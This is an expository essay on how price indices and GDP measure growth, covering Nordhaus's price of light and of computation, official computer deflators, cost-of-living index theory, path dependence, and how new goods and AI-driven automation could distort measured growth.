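Efficiency and the price of energy determine the running cost of light. The filament bulb of 1990 produces about 14,200 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, so if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand lumen-hours cost 0.7 cents. The compact fluorescent bulb produces 68,300 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, which lowers the cost to 0.15 cents per thousand. The full price of light also includes the cost of the lamp or bulb.

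Dividing this price by the hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy light, which avoids comparing dollars across centuries. By Nordhaus's estimate, Palaeolithic people worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours. Babylonians needed about 41 hours to buy enough lamp oil for the same amount of light, according to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), and Americans around 1800 needed about five hours to buy enough candles. By 1992, an American with compact fluorescent bulbs could earn the money for it in less than a second. An hour's work therefore bought at least 18,000 times as much light in 1992 as in 1800.

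Part of that gain came from higher wages, which made most things more affordable. The money price of light, adjusted for inflation, was less than 0.1% of its 1800 level by 1992, according to Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus*. It fell by an average of at least 3.5% a year.

Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson's work on British lighting prices shows a similar fall over a longer period. In Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which uses their data, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in year-2000 pounds.

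### Why conventional indices missed the fall

According to the economist Paul Ormerod, a conventional price index for lighting rose between 900 and 1,600 times as much as Nordhaus's price of light. This implies that the conventional index overstated price growth by 3.6% to 3.9% a year from 1800 to 1992.

One reason is that the index followed the prices of the lamps and fuel people buy, rather than the price of the light itself. When a household replaces a filament bulb with a compact fluorescent, its light costs almost four fifths less to run. But the price of a kilowatt-hour stays the same, and the new bulb may well cost more than the old one.

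The index also missed the gains that came with each new technology. Suppose statisticians follow the price of kerosene until most households have electricity, then follow the price of electricity instead. They link the two series so that the index doesn't jump on the day of the switch. If light from kerosene costs 5 cents per 1,000 lumen-hours that day and light from electricity costs 1 cent, households that switch pay 80% less for light, but the index stays flat. If statisticians do this at every step from candles to fluorescent bulbs, the index records only the price changes that happened while each product was in it. It therefore misses most of the progress in lighting, which came from replacing one product with another.

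### From lighting to real wages

Nordhaus then estimated how much real wages had grown if price indices missed similar gains in other products. He sorted consumer spending by how much technology had changed each kind of product, and assumed larger errors for products that had changed more. *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* (Gordon, 2021) reports that American real wages rose 13- to 18-fold between 1800 and 1992 on official data, 40-fold if price indices overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, and 190-fold if they overstated it by 1.4%.

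Charles Hulten, who discussed the paper at the conference where Nordhaus presented it, thought the higher estimate was implausible. Gordon makes the same point with his own numbers. If real incomes had grown that fast, the median household in 1800 would have lived on $143 a year at 1992 prices. That is 39 cents a day, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes and nothing else. Gordon extends the calculation back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died. He assumes that official data would have shown no growth between 1569 and 1800 and would have understated true growth by 1.4% a year. A household of Bruegel's time would then have had less than an ounce of potatoes a day, yet the people in his paintings look well fed.

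This is a strong objection to the 190-fold estimate, but not to the 40-fold one. On Gordon's figures, a 40-fold rise implies that a household in 1800 had about $2 a day, enough for six or seven pounds of potatoes. People could survive on that, though in extreme poverty. The objection does not cast doubt on the price of light either. The weak step is applying the errors found for products that technology transformed to the budget of a poor household, which had to buy food first.

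Gordon concludes that official indices must also have understated inflation for some major products at some point, and he gives clothing as an example. Between 1914 and 1993, the clothing component of the American consumer price index rose 7.6-fold, while the price of the median dress in the Sears mail-order catalogue rose 32.7-fold. He found little change in the quality of the dresses. Statisticians had compared the prices of identical garments from one date to the next, so they missed the increases that retailers made when they introduced new styles.

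Ignoring the change from one model to the next therefore made inflation look too high for lighting and too low for dresses. The Sears figures come from one retailer, and Gordon could study quality closely only for dresses. But they show that we can't assume an error found in one product applies to the rest of the economy.

### Computation from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, applies the same approach to 253 calculating devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The earliest machines did little but add, so he compares them by how fast they added. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he uses a formula that combines speed with memory and other features. For later computers, he uses benchmarks, which time tasks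 such as playing chess and simulating fluid flow.

Joining such different measures could have introduced large errors. To check the joined series, a colleague timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation. The joined series gave 410 billion, a small difference relative to the total increase.

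Nordhaus calculates the price of a computation by spreading each machine's cost over its working life and adding estimated operating costs. He assumes a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages.

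Hardly any of this happened before 1945. In a test of 1909 by Burroughs, which made calculating machines, a clerk with a machine needed a minute and a half for sums that took him nine minutes by hand. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates of decline, which look higher than ordinary percentages when prices fall fast. Converted to ordinary percentages, they are:

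| Period | Fall in the real price of computation per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

Electricity became cheaper far more slowly than computation. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell about 6% a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computation fell about 37% a year in the six decades after World War II.

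Official indices also showed computers getting cheaper, but much more slowly. BEA's real price index for computers and peripheral equipment fell by about 16% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computation fell by about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. He believes official indices miss some gains because they price a computer's components rather than the tasks it performs.

But he thinks a more important reason is that buyers get much more from a computer than computation. In late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for things like the hard drive, the case, assembly and software, which probably did not get cheaper as quickly as processors. Even a correct price index for computers should therefore fall more slowly than the price of computation.

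### Computation since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continue the history to 2022. They match benchmark scores for processors with the chips' prices, so their series follows chips rather than whole computers and does not join directly onto Nordhaus's. Converted to ordinary percentages, the annual falls are:

| Period | Real price of computation on ordinary processors | Official producer price index for chips |
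|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 36% | 6% |
| 2005–15 | 19% | 5% |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 3% |

The official index missed most of the fall until 2015. The agreement was close afterwards, but the 3% is an average of four benchmarks that differ widely. The price of computation rose on one of them and fell by between 5% and 11% a year on the other three.

The prices of ordinary processors also became a less complete guide to the price of computation, because programmers were moving demanding work, such as machine learning, to graphics processors. The price per calculation on graphics processors fell by about 17% a year between 2015 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much work had moved, so they tried several assumptions. If graphics processors did 5% of computation by the end of the period, the combined price fell by 4% a year. If they did half, it fell by 17% a year. The prices and speeds of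 the chips are public, so the rate of decline is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how computation was divided between the two types of chip.

### Official computer deflators

Until December 1985, BEA held its price index for computers at 100, so a thousand dollars spent on a computer counted as the same real quantity in 1984 as in 1964, regardless of how much more the later machine could do. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, describe how BEA worked with IBM to replace this with hedonic indices. The new indices first covered 1969–85, and BEA later extended them back to 1959. In 1996 it also began using separate price indices for memory and logic chips, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*.

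When American growth picked up in the late 1990s, some observers suspected that the hedonic method was creating much of it. Landefeld and Grimm tested this by comparing a hedonic index with one that Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms had built in the traditional way, by following the prices of identical models. Between late 1994 and late 1998, desktop computer prices fell 30.6% a year on the traditional index and 31.0% a year on the hedonic one.

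The traditional method, which follows the prices of identical models, worked for computers because old and new models were on sale together. When a faster chip came out, sellers had to cut the price of computers with the old chip, and the index recorded the cut. The method fails when the old product keeps its price until it disappears, as kerosene did in the lighting example.

With these deflators, Landefeld and Grimm calculate how much private investment in computers and software added to American growth:

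| | 1973–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth per year | 2.78% | 4.15% |
| Contribution of computers | 0.16 points | 0.37 points |
| Contribution of software | 0.08 points | 0.31 points |
| Computers and software together | 0.24 points | 0.68 points |

Computers and software thus accounted for about a third of the 1.37-point acceleration. Whelan's higher figure, 0.6 points from computers alone, covers 1996–98 and measures total computer output rather than private investment.

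The contribution of software is probably understated. BEA measured the price of software that firms wrote for themselves by what it cost to produce, which in effect assumes that programmers' productivity barely grew. It used the same assumption for part of the price of custom software.

### Deflator errors and small weights

Better price data can correct a faulty deflator, but a good that people spend little on will still have a small weight in GDP. Jeff Tsao and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that spending on light has stayed at about 0.72% of GDP for 300 years. Multiplied by this share, an error of 3.6% to 3.9% a year in the deflator for light lowers measured GDP growth by less than 0.03 percentage points a year. Over 1800–1992, this adds up to about 5%. If official statistics show a 13-fold rise in real wages over the period, pricing light correctly would make it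 about 13.7-fold.

The small weight matters much more. Suppose light becomes a thousand times cheaper, people buy a thousand times as much of it, and nothing else in the economy changes. Measured output doesn't grow at all if the deflator misses the entire price fall, but even with a perfect deflator, a chained index rises by just 5%. A fixed-base index at the original prices would show output growing about eightfold.

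Lighting's share of spending stayed steady as it became cheaper because the quantity of light people bought rose about as fast as its price fell. This is consistent with an elasticity of substitution near 1. Lighting had little effect on GDP because its share was small throughout, not because progress had made it small.

Computing's weight was even smaller at first, but it grew. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. A given improvement in such equipment therefore counted about 23 times as much for the economy in 2000 as in 1945. The small initial weight explains how the price of computation could fall by more than a third every year in the decade after the war without visibly affecting growth. Even a perfectly accurate deflator would not have made the effect visible.

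The deflator mattered more by the late 1990s. Landefeld and Grimm calculate that measured GDP growth would have been at most a quarter of a percentage point a year lower if BEA had ignored all quality improvements in personal computers and recorded only the average price of a machine. Their calculation implies that computers had a weight of about 1% of GDP.

That weight also roughly limits how large any remaining error could be. If computer prices had fallen as fast as Nordhaus's price of computation, BEA's index would have understated growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1990 and the early 2000s. If computation is only a quarter of what buyers get from a computer, as the Dell example suggests, and BEA measured the rest correctly, the error would be closer to 0.1 points.

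Much smaller errors can matter more when they affect a larger part of the economy. When Landefeld and Grimm wrote, BEA still measured about 20% of GDP, including education and some financial services, wholly or partly by costs and inputs. Replacing one such measure, for banking, had raised measured GDP growth by an average of 0.05 percentage points a year, nearly twice the effect of pricing light correctly. If productivity growth in the remaining 20% were understated by one percentage point a year, measured GDP growth would be 0.2 points too low.

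## Cost-of-living theory and growth in welfare

Better price data would correct the deflators for lighting and computers, but economists would still have to combine thousands of prices and quantities into one growth figure. They judge that figure against the change in what a household would have to spend to reach a given standard of living. This comparison gives a single answer only under some conditions. Otherwise, two economists with perfect data on the same household can both be right when one reports that its living standard has risen 201-fold and the other reports a rise of 25%.

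### The Konüs index and welfare growth

The expenditure function, e(p, u), gives the least a household must spend to reach well-being u at prices p. The Soviet economist Alexander Konüs used this idea to define a cost-of-living index, which compares the cost of one standard of living at old prices p₀ and new prices p₁:

K(u) = e(p₁, u) / e(p₀, u)

A Laspeyres price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket. The Konüs index tracks the minimum cost of maintaining a fixed standard of living, u, allowing for changes in what the household buys as prices change. Its value can depend on u because the cost of living may rise faster for a poor household than for a rich one.

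Well-being has no natural unit. Purchases show which of two baskets a household prefers, but not how much happier it would be with one than with the other. Economists therefore measure well-being by what it would cost at some fixed set of prices. If a household moves from u₀ to u₁, its welfare grows by a factor of

e(p₀, u₁) / e(p₀, u₀) at old prices, and

e(p₁, u₁) / e(p₁, u₀) at new prices.

In dollars, the gain at old prices is the equivalent variation, e(p₀, u₁) − e(p₀, u₀), the extra money that would have made the household as well off at the old prices as it is now. The gain at new prices is the compensating variation, e(p₁, u₁) − e(p₁, u₀), the money the household could now give up and still be as well off as before. Dividing the growth of money income by K(u₁) gives welfare growth at old prices, and dividing by K(u₀) gives it at new prices.

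### The same gain at old and new prices

Suppose a household has $100 a year. It needs 80 units of food, has no use for more, and spends the rest of its money on computation. Both goods cost $1 per unit, so it buys 20 units of computation. Then computation becomes a thousand times cheaper while income and the price of food stay the same, so the household buys 20,000 units.

At the old prices, 80 units of food and 20,000 of computation would have cost $20,080. The equivalent variation is therefore $19,980, and by this measure welfare has grown 201-fold. At the new prices, the original standard of living costs $80.02, so the compensating variation is $19.98, and by this measure welfare has grown by 25%. The two variations differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, although they describe the same change for the same household.

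If food becomes a thousand times cheaper instead, the household still eats 80 units, now for 8 cents, and buys 99.92 units of computation. In that case welfare grows more at new prices:

| Good that becomes a thousand times cheaper | Welfare growth at old prices | Chained index | Welfare growth at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 201-fold | 4.0-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Food | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.0-fold |

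Computation is a luxury for this household, meaning the household would spend a larger share of its budget on it if it were richer. Cheaper computation therefore lowers the cost of a high standard of living far more than the cost of a low one. The calculation at old prices depends on the cost of the new, high standard, while the calculation at new prices depends on the cost of the original, low one. In general, measured welfare growth is higher at old prices than at new prices when luxuries get cheaper, and lower when necessities do.

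The Gerschenkron effect is a separate gap, between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, and it can remain even when homothetic preferences make the two measures of welfare growth agree. In the economy of computation and care, output grew 32-fold on the Laspeyres index and twofold on the Paasche index, but welfare grew 3.76-fold at both sets of prices. The indices disagree because they price fixed baskets, even though people could reach the same well-being more cheaply by buying something else.

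The two indices still set limits on welfare growth, however large the change in prices. The basket a household buys today is one way to reach today's standard of living, so at the old prices that standard can't cost more than today's basket. Welfare growth at old prices is therefore at most the Laspeyres index. By the same reasoning, welfare growth at new prices is at least the Paasche index. If preferences are homothetic, welfare growth lies between the two indices.

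### Superlative indices

Nobody can observe an expenditure function directly, so statisticians need formulas that use only prices and purchases. Some formulas are exactly right for people with particular preferences, as the Laspeyres and Paasche indices are for people who always buy goods in fixed proportions.

In 1976 the economist Erwin Diewert looked for index formulas that would suit a wider range of preferences. The Fisher index is exact for quadratic preferences, and the Törnqvist index is exact for translog preferences. Either family can closely approximate any smooth homothetic preferences near a given set of prices, including how spending shares respond to price changes. Diewert called an index "superlative" if it is exact for a family this flexible.

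Indices like the Törnqvist work well because they account for changes in spending shares. The Törnqvist index averages each good's first and last shares, which is exactly right if the share changes linearly with the logarithm of the good's price. Any smooth curve is nearly linear over a short enough step, so the average is then a close approximation.

*Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) bounds the error in a chained index. As the steps get smaller, the error in a single Laspeyres or Paasche link shrinks with the square of the step, and the error in a Fisher or Törnqvist link shrinks with its cube. Halving the step cuts the error of a Fisher link to about an eighth but doubles the number of links, so the error of the whole chain falls to about a quarter.

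That result describes what happens as steps shrink, and it gives no assurance about large ones. The economy of computation and care, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, shows how quickly a single direct comparison gets worse:

| Fall in the price of computation | True growth | Direct Törnqvist | Direct Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1/2 | 1.3726 | 1.3727 | 1.3732 |
| To 1/32 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.31 |
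| To 1/1024 | 3.76 | 4.86 | 8.00 |

The Fisher index is wrong by less than 0.05% if the price halves, but it is more than twice the true figure if the price falls by a factor of 1,000.

Short steps solve this problem but not the problem of preferences that change with income. Over a single short step, a Törnqvist index still closely approximates the change in the cost of a standard of living between the household's standards at the start and end of the step. But each link in a chain refers to a different standard. In a growing economy, the early links measure changes in the cost of living for a poor household and the later links measure them for a rich one, so the total may not equal the change in the cost of any single standard of living.

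### The condition for path independence

Charles Hulten in 1973, and Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy in 1974, worked out when this difficulty disappears. Samuelson and Swamy showed in their "homogeneity theorem" that the Konüs index is the same at every standard of living if and only if preferences are homothetic. Hulten showed that the chained index with infinitely short steps is certain to give the same total for every route between two points only if preferences are homothetic and, for a whole economy, everyone shares them.

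It is easy to prove that homothetic preferences are sufficient. With such preferences, the expenditure function splits into two parts:

e(p, u) = c(p) × F(u)

Here c(p) is the cost of one unit of well-being, and F(u) is the number of units. When prices change slightly, the cost of a fixed standard of living changes by the average price change, with each good weighted by its share of spending, sᵢ:

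d ln c = Σ sᵢ × d ln pᵢ

The right-hand side is also one very short link of a chained price index. Adding up the links gives ln c(p₁) − ln c(p₀), which depends only on the first and last prices. Since income is c(p) × F(u) at each date, dividing its growth by the chained price index leaves F(u₁) / F(u₀), which is welfare growth. If everyone has the same preferences, everyone has the same spending shares, so the result holds for the whole economy however income is distributed.

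The food-and-computation household shows what goes wrong when preferences are not homothetic. Suppose two countries consist of such households, each with an income of $100, and that food and computation both cost $1 per unit. In both countries, incomes then double and the price of computation falls to $0.10, while food still costs $1. Every household now buys 80 units of food and 1,200 of computation.

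In one country, incomes double first. Computation then makes up 60% of spending while its price falls, and the chained index shows 8.0-fold growth. In the other, the price falls first, when computation makes up only 20% of spending, and the index shows 3.2-fold growth. A country that followed the first route and then retraced the second would return to its starting point, but its index would be 2.5 times as high. The changing taste for hats caused similar drift, but here tastes stay the same and only income changes the share of spending that goes to computation.

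Hosseiny (2019), *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies of China*, simulates two countries over a century. Their people need a minimum amount of food, and then increasingly want services. The countries start and finish with identical prices and output, but measured growth is 3.7% a year in one and 2.2% in the other.

In an earlier version of the model (Hosseiny 2015, *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and Its Consequences*), every sector's output grows 19-fold over a hundred years, but measured total growth is 31-fold in one country and 8-fold in another. A chained total can grow more than every good in it if each good grows fastest while its share is large. For example, food output might grow fastest while people are poor, and services once they are rich. If each good instead grows fastest while its share is small, the total grows less than 19-fold.

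Hosseiny concludes that the steady 2% growth of the United States is mainly a product of how economists measure it. His simulations show that path dependence could be large, but not that it was large for the American economy. Showing this would require data on how spending changes with income and which prices fell.

The condition that everyone shares the same preferences also matters. Suppose Ann buys only bread and Ben buys only music. Each has homothetic preferences, and together they always have $100. They split the money equally at the start and at the end, but the split can change in between. If the price of music halves while Ben has $90, the chained index rises by 87%. If it halves while he has $10, the index rises by 7%, even though the start and end points are the same. In *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*, Baqaee and Burstein avoid averaging over different people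 by measuring how far the economy's consumption possibilities could shrink while leaving everyone as well off as before.

### Correcting for higher incomes and changing tastes

*Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2023) keeps the chained formula but replaces its weights. It weights each price change by what people would have bought at that moment's prices if they had already had their final living standard and tastes, rather than by what they actually bought. The resulting welfare measure is the equivalent variation.

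Spending on healthcare, for example, has grown relative to spending on manufactured goods. If this is because Americans are older and richer, price changes in the 1950s should be weighted by how much healthcare Americans want today, but a chained index weights them by what people wanted in the 1950s.

One finds the missing shares by starting from actual spending in the final year and working backwards, adjusting the shares only for how people would have responded to prices. This requires the elasticity of substitution but not a separate estimate of how spending depends on income. Baqaee and Burstein find that, for modest changes, a chained index includes only half the effect of a shift in spending caused by changes in income or tastes. The shift builds up gradually in the chained index, whereas the welfare measure applies all of it from the start.

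This makes the Baumol slowdown look larger. Measured total factor productivity in the United States grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that it grew by only 47% in welfare terms if the entire shift towards slow-improving industries came from higher incomes and changing tastes. That correction lowers annual growth by about 0.13 percentage points. If the shift came entirely from changes in relative prices, no correction would be needed, so 47% is best read as the low end of a range.

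Jaravel and Lashkari allow only for the effects of income in their main estimates, but they need no elasticity of substitution. They compare what households at different incomes buy in the same year. Their corrected growth rate is

(growth in money spending − inflation for the household's own purchases) / (1 + Λ)

Λ is the extra cumulative inflation since the base year, in per cent, that applies to a standard of living 1% higher. If prices have risen less for the rich since the base year, Λ is negative and true growth exceeds measured growth. In the food-and-computation example, an extra dollar after the price has fallen raises spending by 1%, which a chained index counts as 1% growth. But the dollar buys 1,000 units of computation, which would have cost $1,000 at the old prices. Existing purchases would have cost $20,080 at those prices, so growth at old prices is about 5%, five times what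 the chained index shows.

To apply the formula, Jaravel and Lashkari linked prices to spending on 598 types of product at each level of income. They found that prices rose by about 875% for the poorest Americans between 1955 and 2019, and by 700% for the richest, so luxuries became relatively cheaper.

| Average real consumption per household, 1955–2019 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
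| No correction | 270% | 2.07% |
| Corrected, at 1984 prices | 267% | 2.05% |
| Corrected, at 2019 prices | 232% | 1.89% |

At 2019 prices, the correction lowers growth because the uncorrected figure understates Americans' consumption in 1955 by about 11.5%. Americans were poorer in 1955 and so spent more of their money on necessities, which were relatively cheap then. At 1984 prices, the uncorrected figures understate consumption in both 1955 and 2019 by about 2%, so the correction hardly changes growth. By the same reasoning, the correction at 1955 prices would raise growth above 270%.

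The correction of 0.18 percentage points a year at 2019 prices is larger than the 0.11-point gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures over the same period. But it depends partly on sparse data. For the years before 1984, Jaravel and Lashkari had detailed spending surveys only from 1960 and 1972, and they interpolated the years between. For 1984–2019, where the data are much better, the standard method understates consumption in 1984 by only 3.2% at 2019 prices.

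Both papers lower estimates of American growth, but for opposite reasons. Baqaee and Burstein value the gain at old prices and consider what happens if people want more of the slow-improving services as they get richer. Jaravel and Lashkari, whose correction is larger, value the gain at new prices and find that the things richer people buy have become relatively cheaper. The difference may come partly from the level of detail, since some luxuries can get cheaper while services as a whole become more expensive. The two corrections therefore can't simply be added together, and neither shows that GDP overstates growth as a general rule.

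### Reservation prices for new goods

A product that doesn't exist yet has no price to put into an expenditure function. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating it as if it were already on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. Its arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. Suppose a device sells for $100, and demand would fall in a straight line to zero at $500. Buyers gain an average of $200 per device beyond what they pay, twice their spending. If the device accounts for 0.5% of all spending, welfare rises by about 1%, and an index that starts with the first recorded price misses all of it. This method is hard to apply because nobody observes demand at prices where nobody buys. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant and above 1, the reservation price is infinite, and a new good with a share s of spending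 multiplies welfare by (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)). For the same 0.5% share, the gain is about 1% with σ = 1.5 but only 0.25% with σ = 3.

### AI-scale price changes and the limits of market data

The American corrections are small because prices for rich and poor diverged slowly, by about 0.35 percentage points a year. The gap would be far wider if AI made some luxuries a thousand times cheaper within a decade while food and housing prices stayed the same. Welfare growth measured at old prices could then be many times real GDP growth, while welfare growth measured at new prices could be lower than real GDP growth. If AI mainly made necessities cheaper, growth would instead be higher at new prices than at old ones. Even an accurate chained index could not be used to tell which case applied, because it gives only a single growth rate.

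Market data may not settle the matter either. A second household with $100 might spend 80% of its budget on food and 20% on computation, whatever its income and whatever the prices. As computation becomes a thousand times cheaper, this household buys the same things as the first, 80 units of food and $20 worth of computation throughout. But its preferences are homothetic, so its welfare grows 4-fold at either old or new prices, while the first household's grows 201-fold or 1.25-fold, depending on which prices are used. If neither household's income changes, we can't distinguish the two from their purchases.

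Data on richer households can distinguish them, provided those households have the same preferences. *Measuring Welfare by Matching Households Across Time* (Baqaee, Burstein and Koike-Mori, 2023) applies this idea to British spending surveys from 1974 to 2017. To value a household's 2017 living standard at 1974 prices, it finds a household in each earlier year that was equally well off and uses that household's purchases as weights. The results show that adjusting for inflation with official figures overstates growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year for the poorest households and understates it by about 0.36 points for those near the top.

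Baqaee and colleagues could not value the living standards of the richest 2% or so in 2017, because nobody in the earlier surveys had been as well off. The gap would be much larger after an AI boom. If most people in 2040 were better off than anyone is today, hardly any of them could be matched to someone today, and estimates of their welfare at today's prices would depend on guesses about what people that well off would have bought. It would be easier to calculate what today's living standard would cost at 2040 prices, since this requires only that some people in 2040 still live as people do now.

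Jaravel and Lashkari's method gives a figure for every household, and in their simulation these figures were almost identical to the true values. But Baqaee and colleagues constructed other examples, in which the range of living standards shifts over time, and found that the method could produce large errors or fail to converge, even with more data.

Comparing rich and poor also assumes that a poor household would spend like a rich one if it had the money. Maes and Malhotra (2024), in *Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity*, point out that a survey of many people at one time does not identify individual demand when people's preferences differ. Their approximations allow for such differences but are local, so they are least useful for very large price changes.

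Forecasting growth in welfare is harder still, because matching households works only for prices that people have already faced. Baqaee and colleagues warn against using it for hypothetical ones. Baqaee and Burstein's formula can value a future gain at today's prices, but it starts from the final year's spending shares. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how people will respond to prices nobody has seen, and what they will want once they are richer than anyone is now.

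## How new goods can hold measured growth down after full automation

Some of the things people will want once they are richer have not been invented yet. These new goods can lower real GDP growth if their output grows more slowly than that of existing goods, as entertainment's did in the economy that had produced only food. Philip Trammell argues that this could keep measured growth modest even after full automation, when machines can do every task in producing goods, including building more machines. The weak-links argument no longer applies then, but Trammell's does, because the slower measured growth comes from what people choose to buy.

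### Food and string quartets

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) starts from the idea that any one good can add only so much to a person's well-being. Even an infinite supply of apples or iPhones would not make a day infinitely good. The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836, but antibiotics did not yet exist. Trammell and Jones conclude that long-run progress comes mainly from new and better goods.

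In their example, a person's well-being is the sum of what she gets from each good. A quantity c of a good gives her

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

ū is the most benefit she can get from the good, and θ, which is above 1, determines how quickly further units lose their value. The constant c̄ makes u zero when she has none of the good. With θ = 2 and ū = 1, the formula simplifies to c/(c + 1), so one unit gives her half the maximum benefit, nine units give 90% and 99 units give 99%.

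As in the earlier example, food output grows by 5% a year and output of the new good, here string quartets, grows by 1%. Extra food is soon worth very little, so its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Quartets therefore take a growing share of spending, and GDP growth falls towards 1%.

Suppose θ = 2 and ū = 1 for both goods, and people have nine units of food when quartets arrive and quickly get one unit of quartets. If real GDP is 1 just before the invention, chaining with very short steps gives:

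| | On arrival | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth with quartets | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Real GDP with quartets | 9 | 19 | 32 |
| Real GDP without quartets | 1 | 11 | 132 |
| Well-being with quartets | 1.40 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Well-being without quartets | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Real GDP rises ninefold when quartets arrive, because the first performances are worth far more than extra food. A real statistical agency would record less of this gain, since it rarely sees what people would have paid for the first units. Even if the full gain is recorded, the economy without quartets has higher GDP after about 64 years. Yet people with quartets are always better off, because they have as much food and also have music. No amount of food could make up for the missing music, since food alone can't raise well-being above 1.

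If quartets disappeared after 100 years, people would have 132 times as much food as they started with, and nothing else. But chained GDP would be about 1% of its starting level. The index adds quartets while food still has some value and removes them when they make up nearly all spending, so their removal lowers GDP far more than their arrival raised it. This path dependence arises when preferences are not homothetic.

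Trammell and Jones don't think one can defend GDP here by saying that it measures production rather than well-being. That seems right, since the economy with lower GDP produces just as much food as the other and also produces music.

### Fast-growing goods and slow-growing GDP

Five per cent growth in food is unremarkable, but the same thing can happen when output explodes. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell describes an economy that makes a single good and grows by 2% a year. One technological advance then automates all production and also makes a second good possible. Well-being is

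U = ln q₁ + q₂

so one more unit of the first good is worth half as much each time its quantity doubles, while one more unit of the second is always worth the same.

For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30% a year. People already have as much of the first good as they want to buy at the current price, so all the extra capacity goes into the second. With continuous compounding, output rises 67-fold, to one unit of the first good and 66 of the second.

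After that, productivity in the first good grows by 100% a year, while productivity in the second stops growing. The first good's price falls as fast as its quantity rises, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by about 1.5% a year (100%/67), which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%, but people would have been worse off. If well-being from the first good had an upper limit, GDP growth would fall to zero however fast the good's output grew.

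The example doesn't show that GDP would miss the transformation, since GDP grows by 30% a year for 14 years before it slows.

Trammell's 2026 model has no such boom. It has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on its own date. Until then, a good's price is proportional to the time left. A person gets 1 − e^(−q) in utility from q units of any good, which can never exceed 1. Trammell chooses a budget at which people buy only goods that will be free within a year. A person buys −ln(i) units of a good that will be free in i years. Spending on that good, relative to the average good, is −4i × ln(i), and the quantity bought grows at the rate −1/(i × ln(i)).

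| Time until the good is free | Units bought | Spending relative to the average good | Growth in quantity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 years | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 years | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 400% in every row, so GDP grows by a constant 400% a year. That figure depends only on the time scale. If goods took 200 years instead of one to go from their first buyers to a price of zero, GDP would grow by 2% a year. The output of every good would still grow without limit, but people would spend almost nothing on a good by the time its output became very large.

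Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that a similar process helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been nearly constant for so long.

The model explains steady growth well, but it doesn't by itself imply that AI would leave growth unchanged. If machines made every good free ten times sooner, measured growth would be ten times as fast. For GDP growth to stay modest, automation would also have to shift people's spending toward goods whose output grows slowly.

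### A constant flow of new goods

Measured growth can also stay constant when no good's output grows without limit. Suppose a new gadget arrives every 20 years. For those 20 years, people devote 5% of their spending to it. They buy 40% more of it each year while its price falls by 29% a year, so spending on it stays constant. Then everyone has enough of it, and people shift that share of spending to the next gadget. The quantities of all other goods never change.

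GDP grows by 5% of 40%, or 2% a year, as long as new gadgets keep arriving. It rises sevenfold in a century and 52-fold in two centuries. After two centuries, people have ten more kinds of gadget than at the start and the same amount of food and housing. The number of goods has grown linearly, while GDP has grown exponentially. Whether people are close to 52 times better off depends on how much they value the gadgets.

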